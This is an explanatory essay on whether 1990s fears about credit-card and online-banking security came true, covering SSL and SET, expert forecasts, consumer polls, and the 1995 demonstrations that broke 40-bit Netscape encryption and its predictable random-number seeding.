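# Were early security fears about e-commerce and online banking borne out?

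## How online payment worked in the 1990s, and what it means for a fear to be borne out

E-commerce is the sale of goods and services over computer networks. Online banking is the use of those networks to check a bank account and move money out of it. Both existed in the 1980s on dial-up services and private networks, but they reached the general public only after 1993, when the US government opened the Internet to commercial traffic. In August 1994, a start-up called NetMarket sold a Sting CD in one of the first secure sales on the web, according to The History of the Web. The buyer first had to install a special browser with encryption added. Within about a year, a survey by CommerceNet and Nielsen estimated that 2.5 million people had bought something over the Internet, though critics said its sample leaned towards affluent technology users.

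As online trade grew, people argued about whether it was safe. Anderson (2001), in *Protecting E-Commerce Systems*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, recalled a sudden outcry around 1994 and 1995 that the Internet was insecure and that criminals could harvest card numbers on a huge scale. Whether these fears were borne out depends on what exactly people expected to go wrong, and where.

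### One purchase, step by step

*Web Security and Commerce*, a 1997 O'Reilly handbook, describes a teenager who buys a CD from an online music store with her father's credit card. Her order and payment pass through six places.

1. The buyer's computer. She fills in an order form in her browser and types her address and the card number. A hostile program on the machine could search it for card numbers and send them to a thief.
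2. The network. The order crosses cables and switching equipment that belong to many different companies. Anyone who controls a piece of that equipment could read an unencrypted order as it passes, which engineers call "sniffing". A thief could also put up a copy of the store's website and wait for customers to type their numbers into it.
3. The merchant's server. The store's computer receives the order and writes the card number to its disk. An intruder there can take every customer's number at once.
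4. The merchant's bank, or acquirer. The merchant sends it the card number and the amount and asks for approval.
5. The card network, such as Visa or MasterCard, which passes the request on.
6. The issuing bank, which gave the father his card. It checks that the account is good and within its credit limit, reserves the sum, and sends its approval back along the chain. Some weeks later it bills the father.

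From the acquirer onwards, online payments ran on systems that shops had used for years. *Payment Switches for Open Networks* (Gifford, Stewart and colleagues, 1995) described web merchants who checked the card only when they were ready to ship the goods, and reported that most order forms still travelled unencrypted. In a typical $100 sale, according to *Electronic Commerce Protocols and Competitive Strategies* (Reagle and Leida, 1995), the merchant received $98, the issuing bank about $1.23, the acquirer 61 cents and the card network 16 cents. With margins that thin, a fraud rate of even a fraction of a percent matters to whoever bears the losses.

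The Internet had added three places where card details could leak: the buyer's computer, the open network and the merchant's server. A thief could use a stolen number with any merchant who accepted cards without seeing them, whether on the web, by telephone or by post. This is card-not-present fraud. The number need not have come from the Internet, so a fraudulent online order is poor evidence that the number was stolen online. Anderson helped the police with an online case in 1987 in which the culprit got a list of card numbers from his girlfriend, who worked in a supermarket, and used them to buy software from companies in California.

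### The card number as a password

In a shop, an assistant could look at the card and compare signatures. Mail and telephone orders, which spread in the 1970s, removed both checks. Anderson writes that banks responded by using the expiry date "as a password". They also lowered the amounts merchants could charge without approval, and required delivery to the cardholder's own address.

A card number and expiry date made a bad password because, unlike an ordinary password shared between two parties, they went to every merchant the cardholder paid, and neither changed until the card expired. Anyone who copied them could pay as the cardholder. The issuing bank's approval meant only that the account had credit left, not that the person at the keyboard owned the card. Address checks helped somewhat with domestic orders, but banks could rarely verify an address abroad. Around 2000, American Express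 announced card numbers that would work for only one purchase, which would have made a stolen number close to worthless.

When a cardholder disputed an online order, the bank usually took the payment back from the merchant and charged the merchant a handling fee, a process called a chargeback. US law capped the cardholder's share at $50, and according to O'Reilly's handbook, card companies mostly did not collect even that. Chargebacks also covered undelivered goods and customers who denied purchases they had made, so chargeback counts don't measure theft alone.

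### What SSL protected

Netscape, whose browser was then the most popular, published its encryption system SSL in the autumn of 1994. *Internet Commerce* (Ross and Kurose, 2000) describes how it works. When the buyer opens a secure page, the store's server sends the browser a certificate, a small file that names the store and contains its public key. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. The browser checks that the certificate was signed by one of the certifying companies on its built-in list. It then generates a random session key, scrambles it with the store's public key and sends it to the server. The browser and server now share a key that no eavesdropper can read, and they use it to encrypt everything that follows and to detect tampering.

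SSL thus dealt with sniffing and, for the most part, with counterfeit websites. It did much less to verify who the two parties were. A certificate named the store without showing that it was reliable or even had permission to accept cards, and nothing in the exchange tied the buyer to the card. SSL also did not protect the card number on the buyer's computer or the merchant's disk. In a comparison that Gillogly (1999) passed on to a cryptography mailing list, the computer security specialist Gene Spafford likened encryption on the Internet to sending an armoured car to carry card details from someone in a cardboard box to someone on a park bench.

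The card companies worried early on about merchants storing card numbers. Banks forbade merchants to keep the numbers after receiving payment, but many large merchants kept them anyway, mostly to index their marketing databases. Reagle and Leida quote a MasterCard executive who did not want 100,000 merchants holding customers' numbers on their computers. SET, the standard the card networks produced in 1996, addressed this by encrypting the number so that the merchant's bank could read it but the merchant could not. It also gave buyers their own certificates. In 2001 Anderson wrote that the industry was letting SET "expire quietly".

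SSL came in two strengths. US export rules limited the version for foreign customers to a 40-bit key, which a graduate student with a laboratory of workstations could crack in hours. The O'Reilly handbook still described it as good enough for most card payments. An attacker had little reason to crack it, because he could not tell beforehand which messages were worth the effort, plenty of unencrypted card numbers were easier to find, and banks could detect and reverse false charges.

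### How online banking differed

Bank customers were slower to go online, and many of those who did bank online didn't use the Internet. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Electronic Banking* (1998) that 7% of American banks offered online banking in June 1997. Of the 185 such banks in its survey, 91% had customers dial directly into the bank's or a supplier's system, and 54% offered access through the Internet (some did both). The OCC (1999), the federal regulator of national banks, estimated that about 103 bank websites allowed transactions at the end of 1997 and 258 by the following June.

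Customers generally logged in with an identification number and a password. Security First Network Bank, which opened in October 1995 as the first bank to run mainly on the web, had applicants fill in a form online and then mail a paper copy with a signature card. The bank mailed them a password, which confirmed their address. Michael McChesney, who had a commercial interest because his company sold the bank's software, described this process in IEEE Spectrum's *Banking in Cyberspace*.

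Customers shared their banking password only with the bank, but gave their card number to every merchant they paid by card. Getting money out of a bank account was also harder. GAO estimated that nearly all online banks let customers move money between their own accounts, but only about half allowed transfers to other banks (with a margin of error of 24 percentage points). Outgoing payments left a record of where the money went. "Only very foolish thieves would send electronic payments to themselves," McChesney wrote. This argument holds as long as thieves cannot use someone else's account to receive the money. Of 93 banks that answered GAO's questions about security, 18 reported attempts at unauthorised access and one reported a successful entry, though GAO did not verify the answers.

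A successful theft, however, came straight out of the customer's balance, and the protection was weaker. Under the US rule in the CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the customer's maximum liability rises from $50 to $500 and then becomes unlimited as they delay reporting the loss.

That rule concerns unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's consent. For example, a thief might obtain a password by phishing, which means posing as someone the customer trusts, and use it to empty the account. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the customer into making the transfer. Encryption and passwords do little to prevent this, since the real customer has logged in to the real bank with the right password. Losses from authorised fraud therefore do not confirm a prediction that hackers would break into customers'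 accounts.

### Four tests for a prediction

"It isn't safe to put your card number on the Internet" is several predictions rolled together, and some of them can be right while others are wrong. Four questions pull them apart:

1. Did the attack happen?
2. Did it come by the predicted route?
3. Did it reach the predicted scale, as a rate and as a total?
4. Did the predicted consequence follow?

A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack is possible. A theft that uses it also proves that some criminal found it worth the trouble.

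How card numbers were stolen determines which remedy would have helped, but it can be hard to establish. In May 1997, according to Associated Press' *FBI says hacker sold 100,000 credit card numbers* (1997), the FBI said that Carlos Salgado, a 36-year-old hacker, had broken into a major Internet provider and used a program to collect 100,000 card numbers from a dozen companies selling online. Press reports called the program a "packet sniffer", which would mean that it intercepted the numbers in transit, as people had feared. Levine (1997), who wrote popular Internet guides, was sceptical. He pointed out in a reply to a cryptography mailing list that someone who can install software on the server has no reason to watch the traffic when the numbers are stored there in files. Anderson still maintained in 2001 that nobody had ever confirmed a case of card theft by eavesdropping on Internet traffic.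 If Levine was right, the public correctly expected bulk theft but was mistaken about where it would happen.

The scale of fraud has to be measured by both total losses and the fraud rate, because the two can move in opposite directions. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same kind. Anderson, drawing on trade publications, put it at about 0.15% for international Visa and MasterCard transactions before a rise in the late 1990s, or $1.50 per $1,000. If a country's online sales grow from $1 billion to $20 billion while the fraud rate on them falls from 1% to 0.2%, total losses still rise from $10 million to $40 million. A warning that shopping online would be dangerous for the shopper was a claim about the rate, while a warning that organised crime would get rich was a claim about the total. Visa was once reported to have said on the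 same day that card fraud was up and that it was down. Anderson tells this as a story about selective statistics, but both statements could have been true if one referred to the total and the other to the rate.

An attack can also happen as feared and lead to very little. In 1985 the Bank of Scotland began to offer home banking over Prestel, British Telecom's proprietary message service. When two hackers, Steve Gold and Robert Schifreen, broke into Prestel, the press and the bankers were terrified, because the pair could easily have captured and altered customers' payments. People then worked through the details and saw that the hackers could not have looted accounts as everyone had imagined. The system allowed payments only between a customer's own accounts and to recipients the customer had already named to the bank, such as the gas and electricity companies. Anderson thought most of the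 famous hacks since then had followed the same pattern, though he was writing in 2001, after only a few years of mass online commerce.

A fear can also fail one of these tests because it identified a real weakness and somebody fixed it. Anyone who takes e-commerce as a precedent for other technologies has to distinguish such fears from false alarms, which people could safely have ignored.

It is hard to judge whether the fear of interception was borne out. In 1995 most order forms crossed the network in readable form, and by Anderson's account this fear drove banks and software companies to devise SSL and SET. If thieves then took few numbers off the network, encryption may have stopped them, or they may never have found interception attractive. One way to tell is to look at the traffic that stayed unprotected. According to the O'Reilly handbook, there were no known public reports in 1997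 of a card number being sniffed on any connection, "encrypted or not". Anderson cites a later survey of 8,081 supposedly secure web servers, of which 32% fell short, mainly through short keys, weak ciphers or expired certificates. If interception had been easy and profitable, gaps of that size ought to have produced some cases.

This suggests that the danger was exaggerated even before the remedy arrived, but the evidence is thin. A cardholder who finds a false charge on a bill cannot tell where the thief got the number, so some sniffing could have gone unnoticed. Very few orders were placed in the years when most were unencrypted, so those years give little evidence of what thieves would have done with the far larger traffic that came later.

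## What experts predicted and what shoppers feared, 1993 to 2001

The argument over online payment began when very few people had tried it. In 1995 BusinessWeek estimated the previous year's card transactions over the Internet at roughly $200 million, according to an extract in Elon University's database of early Internet predictions. Visa cardholders alone had charged $640 billion in 1994, about 3,200 times as much. Most people who found something to buy on the web still ordered it by telephone. With so little experience to draw on, forecasters reasoned from how the network worked or from what they knew of mail-order and telephone fraud.

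### The warnings

Some of the most detailed warnings appeared on com-priv, a mailing list about opening the Internet to business. In May 1994 Nick Szabo, who wanted a form of payment that protected buyers' privacy and worked across borders, posted *Failings of credit cards* (Szabo, 1994), a list of objections. He pointed out that thieves already sniffing passwords could easily pick card numbers out of the same traffic. Copies of e-mailed orders also sat on computers around the world, where any number of administrators could read them.

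Sean Donelan of Data Research Associates quoted more of Szabo's post in a reply three days later. Szabo had asked how a buyer could trust an unknown vendor abroad with a card number, and how the vendor could tell whether the buyer owned the card. He predicted that intimate details would one day leak on a large scale and that card customers would then disappear overnight. He also put existing card fraud at over 3% of transaction volume, about twenty times the rate Anderson later took from trade publications.

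Donelan agreed that the reusable card number was "a dead technology", with or without encryption, but thought that losses were not yet big enough to justify replacing it. He expected banks to make Internet merchants bear the cost of fraud, as mail-order firms did. For the moment, he wrote, the biggest problem was that consumers were afraid to send their numbers at all. He doubted that even the card associations had firm figures on Internet use.

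The business press brought similar worries to a wider public. Richard Crone, who advised financial firms at KPMG Peat Marwick, told BusinessWeek that sending a card number over the Internet was "like getting dressed with the light on when it's dark outside". Joel Friedman, a specialist in banks and credit cards at Andersen Consulting, thought it could become a fantasy for hackers worldwide. The reporter, Amy Cortese, added that a thief on the network could make dozens or even hundreds of false transactions within minutes. Edward Hogan of MasterCard was concerned instead that consumers had heard the Internet was insecure, and said the industry would need a public relations effort to undo that. Crone, Friedman and Hogan all worked for firms with a commercial interest in the issue. The consultants sold advice on such problems, and the card companies wanted customers for the remedies, one of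 which Visa was developing with Microsoft.

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist, doubted that online shopping would work at all. In Newsweek in February 1995, as Elon University records, he remarked in passing that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the Internet. In his new book against Internet hype, *Silicon Snake Oil*, also excerpted by Elon University, he called the network "open turf for fraud" because he could not know who was at the other end of a connection. Bill Cheswick, a programmer at AT&T, answered that these were technical details that people were already fixing. Stoll disagreed, writing that software could never give the same sense of trust as a face-to-face deal and that no network could replace salespeople. His forecast was mainly about whether people would shop online, which is easier to check than a forecast about fraud. By 2007, two-thirds of American Internet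 users had bought something online.

Fewer people considered the security of the buyer's own computer. In December 1995 Steven Levy, Katie Hafner and Roger Adams wrote in Newsweek, according to Elon University, that nobody had yet modified the Internet to stop thieves from taking private information off people's computers. First Virtual, which sold its own payment system, gave a similar warning in early 1996.

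Some engineers thought the public was looking for the danger in the wrong place. In November 1995 Phillip Hallam-Baker of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, told the cypherpunks mailing list that the card companies were really afraid of merchants' servers, because a merchant who connected one incompetently could expose card numbers in bulk. He considered the danger to individual customers a "non issue" because the law protected them. The rule he cited, Regulation E, covers bank transfers and not credit cards, but credit cards had their own $50 cap on customers' liability. He also acknowledged his own interest, writing that people like him would make a nice living explaining which security issues to forget and which to worry about.

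### What a collection of old predictions can hide

Elon University compiled its database to record what people in the early 1990s expected of the Internet, and did not score the entries for accuracy. The compilers first chose 200 "Internet personalities" and searched books, newspapers and magazines for their names, then added other people's predictions as they came across them. Much of the logging was a class assignment. According to Elon, 65 students spent several hours each on it, and the project's leader, Janna Anderson, then checked and cleaned the data for six months. The database contains more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people.

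Nobody can tell from these entries what share of experts was alarmed. Well-known and quotable people were the most likely to be included, and experts who wrote only internal memos, such as a bank's fraud manager, had no chance. The compilers warn that people who wrote whole books about the future, such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, are overrepresented, and that reporters and editors may have altered quotations. The dates are also rough. Several entries from different publications are dated 1 January 1995, apparently because only the year was known.

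A short extract can also make a remark look like a different claim. Crone was talking about the Internet "today", when most order forms still travelled unencrypted, so the safety of later, encrypted orders does not prove him wrong. Jack Rickard, who edited a magazine about dial-up bulletin boards, wrote in May 1995 that the Internet had no security "and I don't think there can be". His article was about how easily people could send messages under someone else's name, though the extract Elon University took from it reads like a sweeping verdict on e-commerce.

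Other entries are more specific. Daniel Dern, a writer for Network Computing, said in 1994 that within three years at the latest nobody should have to send a readable password over the Internet, according to Elon University. This was partly a hope. In a 1995 interview that Elon University excerpts, Marc Andreessen of Netscape described a way to encrypt the card number so that the merchant would receive only an unreadable "blob", and said Netscape might begin offering it later that year. SET used the same idea. The software industry therefore knew of a remedy for theft from merchants' computers before mass online shopping began, and warnings about such theft cannot have come as a surprise.

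The collection stops in 1995, just as encryption was spreading. Most of the reassurance came later.

### The case that the fears were exaggerated

An early attempt at reassurance came in September 1995, when the telephone company MCI advertised a security service for banks. Its senior vice president Vinton Cerf, a co-inventor of the Internet, compared the service to an armoured car and said in the announcement, quoted by Elon University, that banks could now have the security of a private network at much lower cost. Gene Spafford made the opposite point in his remark about armoured cars and park benches, which dates from a talk three months later, according to CERIAS, the security research centre at Purdue University. A longer version of the remark adds that anyone with a screwdriver can control the traffic lights and that there are no police.

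The Christian Science Monitor's *CYBERSPACE EXPERTS SEEK TO ALLAY CONCERNS ABOUT CREDIT CARDS* (1996) gave ordinary shoppers a more direct answer. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book about the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, told the paper that people had overhyped the security problems. He thought the loopholes mattered to large corporations that sent sensitive information between computers, but did not put individuals who bought a few CDs at risk. His view deserves some weight, since someone who wrote about encryption had little to gain from calming people down. Rod Kuckro, of a trade publication on interactive services, said that anyone unwilling to send a card number over the Internet probably shouldn't order by telephone either.

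According to the same article, eShop, an online mall in California, dealt with nervous customers by promising to cover any financial loss from using a card there. Its chief operating officer said that customers did not care how the encryption worked. The guarantee cannot have cost much, given the $50 cap. It did nothing to prevent fraud, but for a shopper it was a better answer than any technical one.

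Another common reply was that restaurants were riskier. Techdirt's *Trust Grows In Online Transactions* (2003) recalled that technically minded people used to make fun of those who were afraid to shop online, telling them that handing a card to a waiter was much riskier. This was reasonable as a comparison of one purchase with one meal, since a waiter sees the whole number and can take the card out of sight. But as Hallam-Baker had pointed out, a dishonest waiter copies cards one at a time, while an intruder on a store's server can copy all the cards stored there. The comparison also leaves out the merchant, who pays when somebody uses a stolen number. Techdirt accepted that shopping online now carried a clear risk, though probably still a smaller one than using a card in a restaurant.

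Merchants' losses did come up at an online event with industry representatives in December 1998, according to InternetNews' *Industry Players Assure E-Commerce Security* (1998). Ken Casser, an analyst at Jupiter Communications, knew of no card number stolen in transmission. Paul Confrey, MasterCard's vice president for e-commerce, said that merchants were seeing a lot of stolen numbers, most of which thieves had obtained offline. He said the biggest fraud problem on the web, measured in dollars, was theft from merchants, not from shoppers. All the speakers wanted people to shop online, but Confrey's statement is more useful than a general assurance because he admitted a problem and identified who bore it.

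American Banker's *Comment* made the broadest case, calling insecurity the principal myth about electronic commerce and the problem "one of perception rather than fact". It said companies should worry more about damaging their brand, choosing the wrong technology, or building a system too complicated for customers to use. It also warned that security might cost more than the fraud it prevented, a serious point that merchants could check against their own books. Its weaker evidence included an industry estimate that a casual hacker would need 38 years to crack a code such as SET's, which is irrelevant where merchants store card numbers unencrypted.

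### Two forecasts with numbers

Most of these statements are too vague to score, but two research firms published figures. The first, Forrester Research, predicted that companies would lose only $1 to fraud for every $1,000 of Internet transactions. It said fraud had cost MasterCard almost $1.50 per $1,000 in 1993, and it put losses at $16 per $1,000 of revenue for toll calls and almost $20 for cellular calls. These figures come from a report in the trade paper Bank Technology News, copied in *FW* (Aaron, 1995), a message that reached an Internet privacy list at the end of 1995. Bud Aaron, who was promoting a way of paying by bank draft over the Internet, added that sellers of virus protection also made money by raising more fear than was realistic.

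The forecast as printed gives no year and does not specify which losses count. The telephone comparisons also make the Internet look too safe, because carrying a stolen call costs a telephone company little, while a merchant who ships a stereo to a thief loses the stereo. Forrester expected the Internet to be only about a third safer than MasterCard, the closest comparison. American Banker's comment repeated the $1 figure and compared it with $25 for land-line calls and as much as $400 for cell phone calls in emerging markets, which made the Internet look even safer without any new evidence about it.

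Celent Communications, a consulting and research firm in Boston, was much gloomier in 2000. American Banker's *Fraud Grinch Seen Costing Internet Merchants $1B* reported the firm's estimate that fraud took 3% of online sales, compared with 0.1% in shops, and as much as 15% at some sellers of popular goods such as books and software. Celent expected losses of $1 billion that year, including $300 million in the holiday season. It expected the rate to stay at around 3% for at least two years and then fall to 2% by 2004 if the card networks did more to fight fraud.

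Celent's figures are consistent with each other. Losses of $1 billion at a rate of 3% imply sales of about $33 billion, and *Online Shopping* (Horrigan, 2008) cites a Census Bureau figure of $7.4 billion for American online sales in the third quarter of 2000, or about $30 billion a year. The 3% rate is harder to check, because Celent suspected that some merchants did not know how much fraud they suffered and that others played it down to attract investors.

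According to the report, merchants absorbed most of the losses, as Donelan had expected six years earlier. They also paid a chargeback fee of $10 to $20 for each fraudulent sale, and their ordinary card fees were 2% to 4% of each payment, compared with 1.5% to 2% for physical shops.

In the same terms, Forrester expected losses of $1 per $1,000 and Celent reported $30. Unless fraud rose thirtyfold in five years, they cannot both have described the same thing correctly. Celent's forecast is also hard to judge because it came with a condition. If the rate was still above 2% in 2004, Celent could say the card networks had done too little. A rate far below 2% would show more clearly that Celent had been too pessimistic.

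### What shoppers told pollsters

In September 1995 a USA Today poll asked PC users how much they trusted different ways of handling money. Jim Ray passed the results on to the cypherpunks list:

| Way of handling money | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|
| Cash machines | 77% |
| Banking by phone | 62% |
| Banking by computer | 57% |
| Writing a card number on a catalogue order form | 43% |
| Sending a card number to a commercial online service | 34% |
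| Giving a card number over the phone | 31% |
| Sending a card number over the Internet | 5% |

The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, which implies a sample of about 430. Only 5% trusted the Internet with a card number, but more than half trusted banking by computer, which at the time mostly meant dialling directly into a bank's system. Fewer than a third trusted ordering by phone, yet shoppers had long done so, so a lack of trust evidently did not stop everyone from paying that way.

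The Georgia Institute of Technology ran much larger surveys on the web itself, through its Graphics, Visualization and Usability Center (GVU). Anyone who saw an announcement could take part. Kehoe and Pitkow, who worked on the surveys, warned in *Surveying the Territory* (1996) that the results might not apply to all web users. They advertised in many places to reach a wider range of people. Their sample closely matched those of telephone surveys in income and sex, but their respondents used the web more heavily. The GVU figures therefore probably understated how worried web users were, because experienced users worried less.

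In the 1996 survey, people rated statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Georgia Tech's *Security Bulleted List* reports a score of 3.39 for the statement that security concerns were a primary reason for not buying on the web, down from 3.56 a year earlier. Women agreed more than men (3.76 against 3.17). The statement that it was "just plain foolish" to give card details through the web scored 2.95, almost neutral. Respondents tended to think the web was riskier than the telephone (3.36), but were nearly neutral on whether it was riskier than an unfamiliar shop (3.06).

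In Georgia Tech's October 1998 survey, the share of people who cited security as a concern depended heavily on the question. *How Concerned about Security for ECommerce* reports that 58% of 1,482 respondents were "very" concerned, with 78% of novices and 44.5% of experts giving that answer. *GVU's Tenth WWW User Survey Graphs* reports the answers of 5,022 people who were asked why they did not buy more online and could choose as many reasons as they liked. Only 28.8% chose security, while 34.6% said it was hard to judge the quality of goods and 2.4% cited a bad experience.

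Forrester interviewed households instead of relying on volunteers. E-Commerce Times' *Online Credit Card Security Fears Waning, But Still a Factor* describes three rounds of interviews, with 120,000 households in early 1998, 95,000 in early 1999 and 10,000 online households in July 1999. The share of online households that felt safe using a card to buy online rose from 15% in early 1998 to 53% in July 1999, while the share that considered the Internet insecure for card use fell from 71% to 40%. People grew more comfortable the longer they had been online, but this cannot explain the whole change, because people who had been online for six to twelve months were less worried in July 1999 than people at the same stage had been in January.

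Other surveys found more unease. In a Harris poll of more than 1,000 American adults for the National Consumers League in spring 1999, 73% were not comfortable giving card details to online businesses, according to InternetNews' *Study*. The sample included people who never went online. InternetNews' *UK Web Users Still Wary of Shopping Online* (1999) reported that half of the more than 50,000 Internet users surveyed in Britain in October 1999 were unhappy about giving card details to online vendors.

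### Whether fear kept people from buying

People who had not bought anything online often blamed security. Pew Research Center's *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* describes a late-1998 telephone survey of 1,993 Internet users, of whom 32% had bought something online. Of the rest, 61% gave card security as a reason for not doing so, or about four in ten of all the users surveyed. In Forrester's survey, 83% of people who had never shopped online called card security the main reason. According to InternetNews' *For Women Shoppers Online, Security Is Top Concern*, Cyber Dialogue, another research firm, found that 40% of online women who had not bought anything were concerned about the security of their information.

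These figures range from 40% to 83%, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them. They also depend on people's explanations of their own behaviour, and someone who doesn't want to shop online may still give security as the reason when interviewed.

Cyber Dialogue estimated that 4.9 million American adults paid by card online in 1997, 9.3 million in 1998 and 19.2 million by the third quarter of 1999, as reported in InternetNews' *Online Credit Card Transactions Doubles in a Year* (1999). Pew Research Center's *Trust and Privacy Online* (2000) surveyed 1,017 Internet users in May and June of that year and found that 48% had bought something online with a card. The figure had been 8% in 1995. The online population grew a great deal between those years, so the increase did not come only from a few early enthusiasts shopping more.

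Many of these buyers were still worried. Jupiter reported in 1998 that 65% of people who had already bought online considered security a major issue. Pew Research Center's *Trust and Privacy Online* reported that seven in ten Internet users in the 2000 survey were concerned about hackers getting their card number. But people who had paid by card online were no more worried than people who had paid by card over the phone, a method that was decades old. In the online group, 54% worried that someone else would get the number, compared with 56% in the phone group. Fewer than 3% of Internet users said that someone had taken their card details online, though some victims could only guess that the theft had happened there.

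The unease lasted well after online shopping had become ordinary. In August and September 2007, Pew surveyed 2,400 adults, of whom 1,684 used the Internet. Horrigan reports that 75% of the users agreed with the statement "I don't like giving my credit card number or personal information online", and that 66% had bought a product online. The statement is broad enough that someone who dislikes marketing e-mail but has no fear of theft could agree with it.

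Horrigan also estimated that if the uneasy three-quarters felt confident, the share of people who shopped online would rise by 7 percentage points, from 66% to 73%. On this estimate, fear explained about a fifth of the remaining non-buyers. (The press release, Pew Research Center's *Online Shopping*, gives 3 points, which in the full report is the effect of finding online shopping convenient.) The 7-point estimate may be too high, because some people may have become confident only after shopping online without trouble, and the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show which came first.

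Fear therefore probably delayed many people's first purchase in the late 1990s and kept a minority away for longer. It affected newcomers most and, in 2007, poorer households. In homes with incomes under $25,000, 44% of users strongly agreed that they disliked giving out their details, compared with 25% in homes above $100,000. Some of the early delay was avoidable. Of the doubters in Forrester's survey, 75% said they would feel more comfortable if they knew they were using a "secure server site", which many stores already offered through SSL.

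### The fears taken separately

The public and the specialists often meant different things when they called online payment unsafe. The non-shoppers in Forrester's survey mainly feared that someone would steal a card number in transit to the store. Card companies and engineers talked more about the security of merchants' servers and about orders placed with already stolen numbers. Break-ins at banks received less attention than these risks, even though the press had panicked over the Prestel hackers in the 1980s.

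People did discuss deception, but they nearly always meant dishonest sellers. Stoll told Computerworld in 1995 that an online business could disappear the next day and leave him "burned", according to Elon University. By 1998 online auctions made up 68% of the complaints to the National Consumers League's fraud centre, up from 26% a year earlier. Shoppers were afraid to send their card numbers, but Susan Grant, who ran the league's Internet Fraud Watch, advised them to pay by credit card if possible, because they could dispute the charge. She also advised them to treat a request for cash as a clear sign of fraud.

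The League also warned that a fraudulent site might tell shoppers that encryption was unnecessary. That is close to phishing, but none of the forecasters quoted here described a criminal who poses as a customer's bank and talks the customer into making a transfer.

| Fear | Who raised it | How much attention it got |
|---|---|---|
| Interception in transit | Szabo, 1994; Crone in BusinessWeek, 1995 | The most, especially from the public |
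| Theft from the buyer's computer | Levy, Hafner and Adams in Newsweek, 1995; First Virtual, 1996 | Occasional warnings |
| Theft of stored data | Hallam-Baker, 1995 | Mostly specialists at first; by 1999, 79% in Forrester's survey did not trust merchants to safeguard card details |
| Orders placed with stolen numbers | Szabo and Donelan, 1994; Confrey of MasterCard, 1998; Celent, 2000 | A great deal in the card industry, little among shoppers |
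| Break-ins at banks | The press and bankers after the Prestel break-in | Limited; 57% of PC users trusted banking by computer in 1995 |
| Loss of public trust | Szabo and Donelan, 1994; Hogan of MasterCard, 1995 | A constant worry for companies selling online |
| Customers deceived into paying | Stoll, 1995; the National Consumers League, 1999 | Some on dishonest sellers, almost nothing on criminals posing as a bank |

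## Demonstrated attacks on online payment, 1995 and 1996

From the summer of 1995, computer scientists tested some of these fears by attacking the software that shoppers used. They worked in public, on invented orders or their own machines, and stole nothing. Their demonstrations show roughly what each attack cost, but whether a thief would have found it worthwhile also depends on how cheaply he could get card numbers elsewhere.

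### Guessing a 40-bit key

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American computer user, sent Netscape's server an encrypted order under a false name, according to Newsbytes' *Netscape Encrypted Data Cracked* (1995). He published a recording of the traffic and challenged people to decipher it. A month later Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, announced that he had done so. His post, which reached a security mailing list as *SSL message broken* (1995), gave the name on the order as Mr Cosmic Kumquat of SSL Trusters Inc.

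Finney had used the export version of SSL, in which the browser and server agreed on a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, as Peter Gutmann (1996) explained in *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*. The 40 secret bits left 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Doligez's program ran on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers and tried an average of 850,000 keys per second. Trying every key would take 15 days at that rate, and on average a search finds the right one halfway through. Doligez found it after eight days, two hours after another team had found it.

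Every extra bit doubles the work:

| Secret part of the key | Possible keys | Time to try them all at Doligez's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export version) | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits (Netscape's plan for card details) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,700 years |
| 128 bits (US version) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A network a trillion times faster than Doligez's would need about 13 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, so the growing speed of computers made no practical difference at this key length.

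In late August 1995, 201 volunteers solved a second 40-bit challenge from Finney in 31.8 hours, and Gutmann calculated that better coordination could have cut this to eight. In its official response, which Peter Shank sent to the press on 17 August, Netscape had put the cost of Doligez's search at roughly $10,000. By January 1996 a hardware company, Integrated Computing Engines, was advertising a cost of $584, in a press release that Khare (1996) forwarded in *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*. The company spread the price of its $83,000 computer over three years of constant use and counted only the 7.7 days needed for the search, but a thief would have had to buy or borrow the whole machine.

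Netscape argued that nobody would spend $10,000 to read one order, and that reading the next would cost as much again. The second point remained true as the price fell, because the 88 unencrypted bits differed from message to message, so an attacker could not test each guess against many recorded orders at once. Gutmann, who opposed the export rules, thought a criminal attack on 40-bit keys "completely uneconomical". Even at $584, a single card number was a poor bargain for a thief who could get a whole list from a supermarket employee.

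In his announcement, Doligez told people not to trust the protocol with a card number. Later, in *press conf*, his answers to journalists, he called Netscape's browser "still quite safe for credit card numbers" but said he would not use it for a bank account password. The distinction is sensible because a bank password can be worth far more than $10,000. It was also timely, since Wells Fargo had just begun to let customers manage their accounts through Netscape.

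Netscape had offered the stronger 128-bit version in the United States since April 1995 but could not legally export it. RSA Data Security had developed the cipher, and its president, Jim Bidzos, told Garfinkel in *Netscape security encryption is cracked* that the industry had warned from the start that 40 bits was too weak. He said the government was supposed to review the limit every year but had not done so.

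### Keys made from the clock

The first break led to a worse one. On 29 August, *Netscape's RNG* (Goldberg, 1995) reported that someone on the cypherpunks list had suggested examining how Netscape's browser chose its random numbers. Netscape would not release the details, so Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, doctoral students at Berkeley, reverse-engineered the program by hand.

A computer cannot produce truly random numbers by calculation alone. It scrambles a starting value, called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce the result. Goldberg and Wagner, in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, showed that on Unix machines the seed depended only on the time of day and two process numbers, which the operating system assigns to running programs.

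An attacker with an account on the same machine could look up both process numbers. He could get the time to the nearest second from the intercepted traffic, which left only the microsecond unknown. For each of the million possibilities, he could calculate the key and a second value that the browser had sent unencrypted. If that value matched the one he had intercepted, he had the right key. The search took about 25 seconds on one workstation.

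An outsider also had to guess the process numbers, which left at most 47 unknown bits, or up to 128 times as many keys as in the 40-bit search. But process numbers are fairly predictable. For example, an e-mail to a non-existent user could bounce back with a recent process number in its header. Goldberg and Wagner expected that an outsider could break the encryption within minutes.

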